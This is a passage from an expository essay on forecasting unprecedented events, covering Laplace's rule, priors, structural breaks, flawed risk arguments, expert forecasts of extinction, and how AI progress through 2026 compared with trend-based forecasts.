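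The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys preferred a prior with more weight near 0 and near 1, which suits a world where many events almost never happen or almost always do. This prior adds half a year with the event and half a year without it. The chance for next year becomes 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, and the chance over thirty years about 12%. With the same evidence, changing the prior has nearly halved the answer.

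Both priors give the event an even chance of happening in the first year, which is far too high for most unprecedented breaks. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives this as the reason that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculated that the rule would give an ambitious research project a 91% chance of success within ten years.

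Laplace's rule also implies that anything will happen eventually, because after 100 quiet years the chance of t more is 101/(101 + t), which shrinks to zero as t grows. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed reserving some of the prior for the possibility that the event cannot happen. If the forecaster reserves half, that possibility has a probability of 101/102 after the 100 quiet years, and the thirty-year chance of the event is only 0.2%. Even a starting weight of 10% on impossibility grows to 92%, which brings the thirty-year chance down to about 2%. The jump is large because Laplace's prior puts most of its weight on high rates, such as 40% or 80% a year. A quiet century all but rules those out, which makes it much more probable that the event is impossible.

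### Where the record starts

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, found another weakness. They imagined a region that had gone a decade without an earthquake. One seismologist counts the decade as a single trial and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Another counts ten separate years and gets 48%. The answer should not depend on how finely people divide the calendar, so Sevilla and Erdil let the divisions become infinitely small. After T quiet years, the chance of the event within the next t years is then

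t/(T + t)

With 100 quiet years behind and thirty ahead, this gives 30/130, or 23% again.

The length of the record matters much more than the size of the trial:

| Years without the event | Sevilla and Erdil's rule, next 30 years | Jeffreys's prior, next 30 years | 95% upper bound, next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 29% | 95% |
| 100 | 23% | 12% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
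| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.9% |

A forecaster should count the years without an event only from when it became possible and somebody would have recorded it. Nobody could have fought a nuclear war before 1945, so the years before then are no evidence about the risk today. The starting date is harder to choose for an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, because the ability to make such a virus has spread gradually.

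The formula gives the newest dangers the highest probabilities because they have the shortest records, and it is least reliable in these cases. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and people have been watching for only a short time. For example, it would give a laboratory that opened a year ago and has not yet cured cancer an even chance of doing so this year, which is too high.

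### Borrowing from similar cases

Davidson's remedy was to replace the even chance in the first year with something more sensible. He wanted to know when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and as cheaply. His method needs four inputs:

- when serious attempts began
- what counts as one trial, such as a year of effort
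- the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N
- the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how quickly failures lower that chance

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1. The table applies the formula to the quiet century, with v set to 1.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next 30 years, after 100 quiet years |
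|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 23% |
| 1/100 | 13% |
| 1/300 | 7% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.7% |

With a first-year chance of 1/1,000, the thirty-year chance would have been 2.9% before the century began. The 100 quiet years have hardly changed it, so the estimate in that row depends almost entirely on the forecaster's opinion.

Davidson tried to base the opinion on reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases. If fewer than one technology a century has transformed work as thoroughly as AGI would, the first-year chance should be below 1/100. If scientific fields that pursue an ambitious goal have at least a 5% chance of reaching it within fifty years, the first-year chance should be above about 1/950. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and said that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. After adding versions that counted researchers and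 computing power instead of years, he estimated in 2021 that AGI had an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence of how close researchers had come, and listed this among the method's weaknesses.

A reader's comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's report, objects that a "first trial" has no clear meaning. The objection is fair for an event such as a new kind of war, which nobody is trying year after year to bring about. But when v is 1, the event has an even chance of happening within about N years, so the forecaster can ask a more natural question: before anything was known, within how many years would the event have seemed as likely as not to happen? Answering that still takes judgment, but people can use past cases to argue about it.

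### New breaks drawn from old ones

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's model of Treasury bill rates takes its prior from breaks in the series itself. Pesaran and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the monthly interest rates from 1947 to 1997 into periods with different behaviour, and found that six breaks, and so seven periods, fitted best.
2. They treated the average level, persistence and volatility of each period as draws from one common distribution.
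3. They used the lengths of past periods to estimate the chance that the current one would end in any future month.
4. Whenever a simulated break occurred, they drew the new period's behaviour from the common distribution.
5. They averaged the forecasts with no break, one break and several breaks, weighting each by its probability.

Six breaks in fifty years suggest a little under an even chance of another during a five-year forecast, and the model gives the no-break case less weight at longer horizons. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000. Over the five years to 2002, the model's typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that did not allow for new breaks. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the outer tenth of the no-break forecast's range two-thirds of the time, but never in the outer tenth of the model's range.

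The test covers one series over five years that happened to include a break, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works. But *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi 2022) describes such instability as widespread in economic series, so economists could apply the same idea widely. The model still gives almost no weight to breaks of an unfamiliar kind.

### Many unlikely breaks

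Unprecedented breaks, like the disruptions that a surprise-free projection leaves out, can each be unlikely even when at least one of them is likely to happen. Suppose a forecaster lists fifty kinds of unprecedented break and gives each an independent 0.1% chance of happening each year. Any particular kind has only a 3% chance of happening within thirty years, but there is a 78% chance that at least one of the fifty will happen, because the chance that none does is 0.999 to the power of 1,500, or 22%.

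The 78% depends heavily on independence. If the forecaster has misjudged all fifty in the same direction, the errors do not cancel. Suppose the true chance is the same for all fifty and is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19% a year, which still averages 0.1%. The chance of at least one break is 14% in the first case and 94% in the second, which averages 54%.

The forecaster can also check the list against history. Fifty kinds of break, each with a 0.1% chance a year, would produce about five first-time breaks a century, so anyone who proposes such a list should be able to name roughly five from the past hundred years. The atomic bomb would count, but as we have seen, it barely affected the trend in American income per person. The chance of a break somewhere is therefore much higher than the chance of a break in the series the forecaster cares about.

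That second chance can be estimated without a list. American income per person has grown for about 150 years without an unprecedented event permanently changing its path, which under Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 17% chance of such a change within thirty years. Unlike the list, this calculation covers kinds of break that nobody has thought of, but it assumes that new kinds arise no faster than they used to. A forecaster who thinks that nuclear weapons began a more dangerous era would count only the 81 years since 1945 and get 27%.

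### What a 23% chance does to a forecast

In the example of the country with two bad years in a century, the forecast with those years removed was 60 points of growth over thirty years, or 82%, with a standard deviation of 11. If an unprecedented break has a 23% chance and would lower growth by 40 points, the full forecast is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 60 with a weight of 77% and one centred on 20 with a weight of 23%. The mean is 60 − 0.23 × 40, or about 51. The table shows the same calculation for lower chances of a break.

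| Chance of the break | Median | Mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| 2% | 60 | 59 | 40 |
| 7% | 59 | 57 | 26 |
| 12% | 58 | 55 | 18 |
| 23% | 56 | 51 | 11 |

Allowing for a break hardly moves the median, because the undisturbed path is still much more likely, but it greatly lowers the bottom of the range. At a 23% chance of a break, the 5th percentile falls from 42 points to 11, or from 52% growth to 12%. The chance of an outcome below 42 points rises from one in twenty to about one in four.

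With a 2% chance of a break, the 5th percentile is almost the same as it would be with no chance of one, because the break lies outside the published range. The 1st percentile drops from 34 to 20. A forecaster can therefore honestly allow for a rare break and still publish a 90% range that barely reflects it.

The size of the break is as much a guess as its probability. If the break subtracted 80 points instead of 40, the median would still be 56, but the mean would fall to 42 and the 5th percentile to −29, which would leave the country a quarter poorer than today. If the break were equally likely to add 40 points or subtract them, as people who call breaks unforecastable tend to assume, the mean and median would both return to 60, and the 90% range would run from 18 to 102.

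### When the model itself is wrong

Scientists can sometimes calculate the chance of an unprecedented event from theory. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the bomb's designers worked out whether its heat could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They concluded that it could not. But they acknowledged that their argument might have a gap, leaving a "distinct possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, as the forecaster Robert de Neufville recounts in an essay on the prediction site Metaculus.

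Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that admission into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for its improbability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a fatal flaw, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance if this argument were flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the published figure.

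Flaws in scientific work are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists would have to retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and not every flawed paper is retracted. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected a reaction in one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His arithmetic was sound, but he could not have listed radioactive decay as a source of error, because nobody yet knew that it was adding heat.

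In an official risk assessment of a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, an influential analysis put the yearly risk that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion. The argument had about thirty steps, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, which anyone alive to make the argument was bound to observe. Their corrected estimate was still tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in connection with such experiments. A figure like that assumes the calculation is correct, so it is of little use as an estimate of the risk.

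One objection is that a flaw might just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Their formula therefore makes little difference to larger estimates. For example, it might change a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

Long-range economic forecasts contain both kinds of number. The no-break forecast above gave a chance of about one in 46 million that the country would be poorer in thirty years. If there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, and in that case a 10% chance that the country ends up poorer, the overall chance is about one in 200. This correction makes the one-in-46-million estimate useless, but it would barely change the median of 60.

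The formula doesn't give a value for P(X given not-A), which covers everything the forecaster failed to think of, and by definition nobody can list those things. Statisticians have had some success with a similar problem, estimating how many kinds of thing they have not yet seen. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the information theorist Alon Orlitsky gave the example of using the words in the first tenth of Shakespeare's plays and poems to estimate how many new ones will appear in the rest. The simplest method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a historian listed forty great disasters and four were the only one of their kind,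 the estimate for the next disaster would be about 10%.

This method gives a rough figure for unconceived events without naming any, though the figure rises if the historian defines kinds of event more narrowly. It also assumes that the process producing disasters stays the same, as Shakespeare's writing roughly did. It estimates how often something new will turn up, but not how much damage it will do.

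Some statisticians avoid choosing a single probability. In *Robust Forecasting*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020) start from a set of forecasts that the evidence cannot distinguish, for instance because a break may occur just as the forecast period begins, and look for the forecast with the best worst-case performance across that set. Suppose a forecaster can say only that the chance of a break lies between 3% and 23%, and is penalised by the square of the error. Minimising the worst expected penalty gives a forecast of 23%. Minimising the worst *regret*, the extra expected penalty compared with someone who knew the true chance, gives the midpoint, 13%. The forecaster still has to choose the limits of the range, and an event that nobody has conceived of may lie outside them.

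### Scenarios and wild cards

Many planners refuse to put numbers on such events. In *scenario planning*, they write several detailed and internally consistent accounts of the future and ask how a strategy would fare in each. Kahn and Wiener's standard world and its eight variations were an early example. Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in business. In the early 1970s its planners presented managers with futures in which the oil-producing countries sharply raised prices, and in 1973 those countries did. Admirers say Shell reacted faster than its rivals, but companies seldom publicise scenarios that did not come true, so one success is weak evidence that the method works.

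A *wild card* is a single event that seems improbable but would have enormous effects, such as the sudden failure of the world's electricity networks. For each one, planners ask what would follow, what early signs it might give, and what they would wish they had done beforehand. De Neufville thinks any sufficiently long-range forecast is in effect a forecast of such events, because life a generation from now will depend on them. He still prefers to estimate their chances. He suggests following a chain of causes forward, as a pedestrian does when a car approaches, and comparing the event with the most similar routine event. A nuclear war, for example, would probably escalate much like a conventional one. He adds that any realistic forecast of this kind should be highly uncertain.

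Critics of scenarios worry most that vivid stories distort judgment. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found that when experts worked through scenarios for a country's future, they raised the probability of one outcome after another until the total was well over 100%. A detailed scenario can therefore make people overestimate the chance of a break that they had previously ignored.

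Scenarios also leave out whatever their writers consider too strange. Kahn and Wiener ruled out 10% annual growth in China, which later grew at close to that rate for three decades. Scenarios are also of limited use if nobody asks how likely the imagined events are.

But a planner often needs much less than an exact probability. In the earlier example of a town choosing between a grain store and a concert hall, the store is the better choice whenever the chance of famine is above about 3.8%. A council that can say only that the chance is between 7% and 23% can therefore choose the store. If its members disagree about whether the chance is 0.2% or 7%, the choice depends on which estimate is right, and a well-written scenario of a famine will not settle that.

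### Skilled forecasters and extinction

The most thorough attempt to estimate the probability of unprecedented disasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons, epidemics and AI, or *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two. They answered 59 questions, first alone, then in groups of their own type, and then in mixed groups, revising their answers as they went. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

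Forecasting contests usually reward accuracy, but they can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) had therefore proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The organisers used this method, and paid for persuasive arguments and for accurate forecasts of nearer events.

They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The first two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the third from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's analysis of the results.

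| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | About 0.4% | 3% |

Sevilla and Erdil's simple formula would have been little help to either group, because its result depends heavily on when the count starts. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, which gives a chance of extinction by 2100 of less than 0.03%. Starting the count in 1945, when people first acquired the means to destroy themselves, raises the chance to 50%. Both groups' estimates fell between these figures, which suggests that they came from judgments about particular dangers rather than from the length of the record.

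The two groups came closest to agreeing where there was history to consult. Astral Codex Ten calculates that past centuries imply about a 20% chance that a natural plague of the size specified in one question will occur by 2100. The specialists said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, both presumably allowing for better medicine. Their estimates differed by a factor of two, compared with about eight for extinction caused by AI. Across the topics, the Forecasting Research Institute found the most disagreement on AI and the least on nuclear war.

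Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little danger of being proved wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

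The design may explain part of the stubbornness. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the organisers had spread the debate across 59 questions instead of spending most of the time on a few central disagreements. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the specialists he met. Readers of the institute's announcement found other problems in the full report. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. And 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists were therefore not a random sample of their professions.

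The wording of the question can matter even more. According to one of those readers, members of the public who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among people used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this on the tournament's participants. A median of 1% therefore fairly summarizes what a group of careful people wrote down, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

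The institute later arranged a longer discussion among 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group put the chance of a catastrophe that ended humanity or its prospects by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

Neither argument nor results have so far settled the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including some on AI progress, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle much either. Someone who now thinks that 1% and 6% are equally likely to be the true chance of extinction by then should, if humanity survives, raise the probability of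 the lower figure only from 50% to 51%.

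## Has progress in AI followed its trends?

The argument about extinction will take decades to settle, but forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked within months, so there is already a record of how they have turned out. Before much of that record existed, researchers disagreed about whether machines would improve gradually up to human ability and beyond, or would suddenly jump past it.

### Gradual or sudden

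Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress in an essay called *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people are trying to build useful AI, and the market rewards even small improvements.
2. Before anybody builds a machine that could transform the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
3. The slightly worse machine will already be very valuable, so firms will use it.
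4. Therefore economic growth will speed up before the most powerful machines exist.

Christiano also made a testable prediction, that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so even his gradual path would be faster than any past growth in world output.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a jump in AI capabilities. He argues that small changes in a mind can have enormous effects. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He also compares AI to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. Each layer changed the pile only slightly, but after the last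 one the reaction sustained itself. If AI that improves AI has a similar threshold, smooth progress up to that point would give no warning of the jump. He doesn't expect economic warning signs either, because regulation and habit may keep AI out of most industries until very late.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, whereas thousands of engineers are trying to make AI more capable. The study of older technologies supports him a little, since it tentatively suggests that measures that get little attention jump more often.

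When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in writing in 2021, they had trouble finding a bet because both expected fairly smooth progress for some years. They settled on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by the prediction-tracking website AI Forecast Ledger. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 67%. But gradual progress faster than Christiano expected would produce the same medal, so the result counts more against his estimate of the speed than against his belief in continuity.

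Earlier records of AI progress mostly show continuity. AI Impacts looked for jumps in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and found none as large as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none in image recognition either, even from AlexNet, the 2012 program that led most researchers to adopt neural networks. The winning error rate in the annual contest had fallen from about 28% to 26% the year before, and AlexNet cut it to about 16%, which put it only three or four years ahead of the trend. But a ten-year threshold is hard to reach in a field that moves this fast, so a break could transform the field and still fall short of it.

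### Human time as a yardstick

Ordinary tests are a poor way to settle this argument, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers have to write a new test. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that nobody can forecast how 2035's models will score, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for them.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. For each model they then fitted a curve, which can be written as

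p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR calls h the model's *time horizon*. It measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, though the model itself may finish in a few minutes.

If β is 1, a model with a time horizon of four hours completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time and sixteen-hour tasks 20% of the time. If β is 0.6, it reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. The same model can therefore have very different horizons, depending on the success rate required.

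OpenAI's GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. That is nearly eleven doublings in six years, and METR fitted a doubling time of about seven months. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that one of METR's researchers discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

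METR revised the scale in early 2026, removing flawed tasks and adding longer ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on the revision, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Over two years, the old rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the new one by 100. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, made up a sizeable share of computing spending. This slowdown had not happened by October 2026.

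As time horizons lengthen, timing people on the tasks becomes expensive and the measurements become less reliable. The newest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the tasks come only from programming and AI research, and that a chart of time horizons does not measure how many jobs AI could replace.

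### The acceleration of 2026

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff who had spent eleven weeks inside the company estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They used an index that puts the results of many tests on a single scale, on which steady growth corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

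In the terms used for income and output, this is a slope change. In one year, Anthropic's models made about as much progress as the old rate would have produced in two. That puts them one year ahead of trend, which would be too little to count as a jump by the measure used for bridges and bombs.

As with income, a level shift would at first look much like a lasting speed-up. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year, a single gain of 6 points on top of that trend and a lasting rise to 29 points a year would both leave it about 12 points up after five months.

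The public evidence could reasonably be read as something like a level shift. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could show a single step, at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, and otherwise an unchanged rate. He thinks the company's unreleased models, which METR included, rule that out. A jump and a faster slope can also occur together. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, and found that this matched the data quite well. He also warned that the error bars are very large, so the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. There is good evidence that the slope is faster, but not for exactly how much.

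METR's staff guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. They thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

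If METR is right about the cause, the acceleration is an unprecedented break, because no earlier period in the data had machines doing much of the research. But many people had foreseen it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, group members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which matches 2 raised to the power 0.8. That is five months ahead of the scenario. They had predicted this kind of break but expected it later. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

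One reason for the surprise is that making researchers faster does not speed up research by the same factor. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and computing power, growing with the square root of their product. Making researchers 1.6 times as productive then speeds up progress only 1.26 times, and speeding it up 1.7 times requires making them 2.9 times as productive. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI had made engineering work about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. By July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred a more than twofold gain for Anthropic's researchers from the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed.

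### A test with a ceiling

Some results from 2026 look far more like jumps. In March the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. People could solve them completely, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

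A rise from 1% to 79% in eight months could come from perfectly steady improvement. A common way to model a test is a logistic curve with its ceiling at 100%:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d)))

where a is the ability of the model and d the difficulty of the test. If a rises by the same amount every month, the score follows an S-curve. These are calculated figures, not actual scores:

| Month | Score if ability rises steadily |
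|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| May | 4% |
| July | 16% |
| September | 46% |
| November | 79% |
| January | 94% |

A forecaster who drew a straight line through March and May would expect about 13% in November. The same steady rise would look like a leap to someone who saw only July and September, and like a stall to someone who saw only the end.

A sudden improvement in ability would also take the score from near zero to near the top, so the two end points alone cannot show whether progress was gradual or sudden. Developers may train models on puzzles like those in a published test, which would raise scores on that test faster than general ability improves. An index built from many tests avoids the ceiling, but dprkay worries that people write new tests in response to current models, which may push the combined index towards a straight line.

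### Did forecasters miss a break, or doubt a trend?

The fullest evidence on why AI forecasts have missed comes from Todd (2026), who scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
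| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
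| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. When those company heads promised something within six months, Todd thinks a reader who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

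Todd mostly blames himself for doubting an existing trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. The METR horizon doubled every seven months at the slow rate and every four at the fast one. Over the 21 months to the end of 2026, the slow rate multiplies the horizon by 8 and the fast one by about 38. A compromise of five and a half months multiplies it by 14, which is too low by a factor of 2.7 if the fast rate holds. Todd also admits that he misread test scores. When ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects the same gain in ability as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

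He attributes a smaller part of the error to giving too little weight to further acceleration, which is the break that METR measured. So the errors up to 2025 came largely from not trusting the recent slope, and those in 2026 from a new change in that slope. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) gives a case where extending the trend worked. People who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and he judged that it had done so by July 2026.

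The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows the same doubt. Its specialists and superforecasters both underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the questions that had resolved and found that, on four about AI tests, superforecasters had on average given the actual outcome a probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%. The typical superforecaster expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the typical specialist in 2030. Hadshar records that teams arguing for slow progress said, among other things, that scaling laws might fail. These are the regularities by which models improve as developers add computation and data, and they were the trend available to extend in 2022. Other participants had argued that recent progress was already faster than predicted.

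Skepticism about fast progress was sometimes justified. Anthropic had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. With weeks to go before 2027, nobody has built a system that clearly meets Anthropic's description.

A total can also grow faster each year while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the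 second and 6.4-fold in the third. Hanson's growth modes work the same way. Extending each company's trend would have predicted the speed-up, which a forecaster who extended the total's old rate would have recorded as a break.

### Barring a deliberate slowdown

Lifland and colleagues now expect that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happened and world output soon began doubling every year, Christiano's four-year doubling would not have come first.

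Most of their methods extend a trend. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research judgment gives a date in the second half of 2027, extending the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. None of these three methods assumes that automation will speed up progress further, so they are no-break forecasts, made from a very recent baseline.

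All the dates hold only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is similar to "no major war" in an economic forecast, but it excludes something that people can choose. In that respect it is closer to the Congressional Budget Office's assumption that laws stay unchanged. Lifland and colleagues want readers to help bring about such a slowdown. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

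To forecast what will actually happen, a reader also has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose the chance of such a system in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and zero with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance of the system is 45%, which is less than even.

The clause does not mention involuntary slowdowns. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a war there could stop deliveries. Taken literally, the forecast already allows for that possibility, but extending a trend line does not account for it. Todd stated the conditions more clearly in his earlier argument for rapid progress. He named four drivers that had to keep working until 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building better software around them. The first three all need chips, so a war over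 Taiwan would disrupt them all at once.

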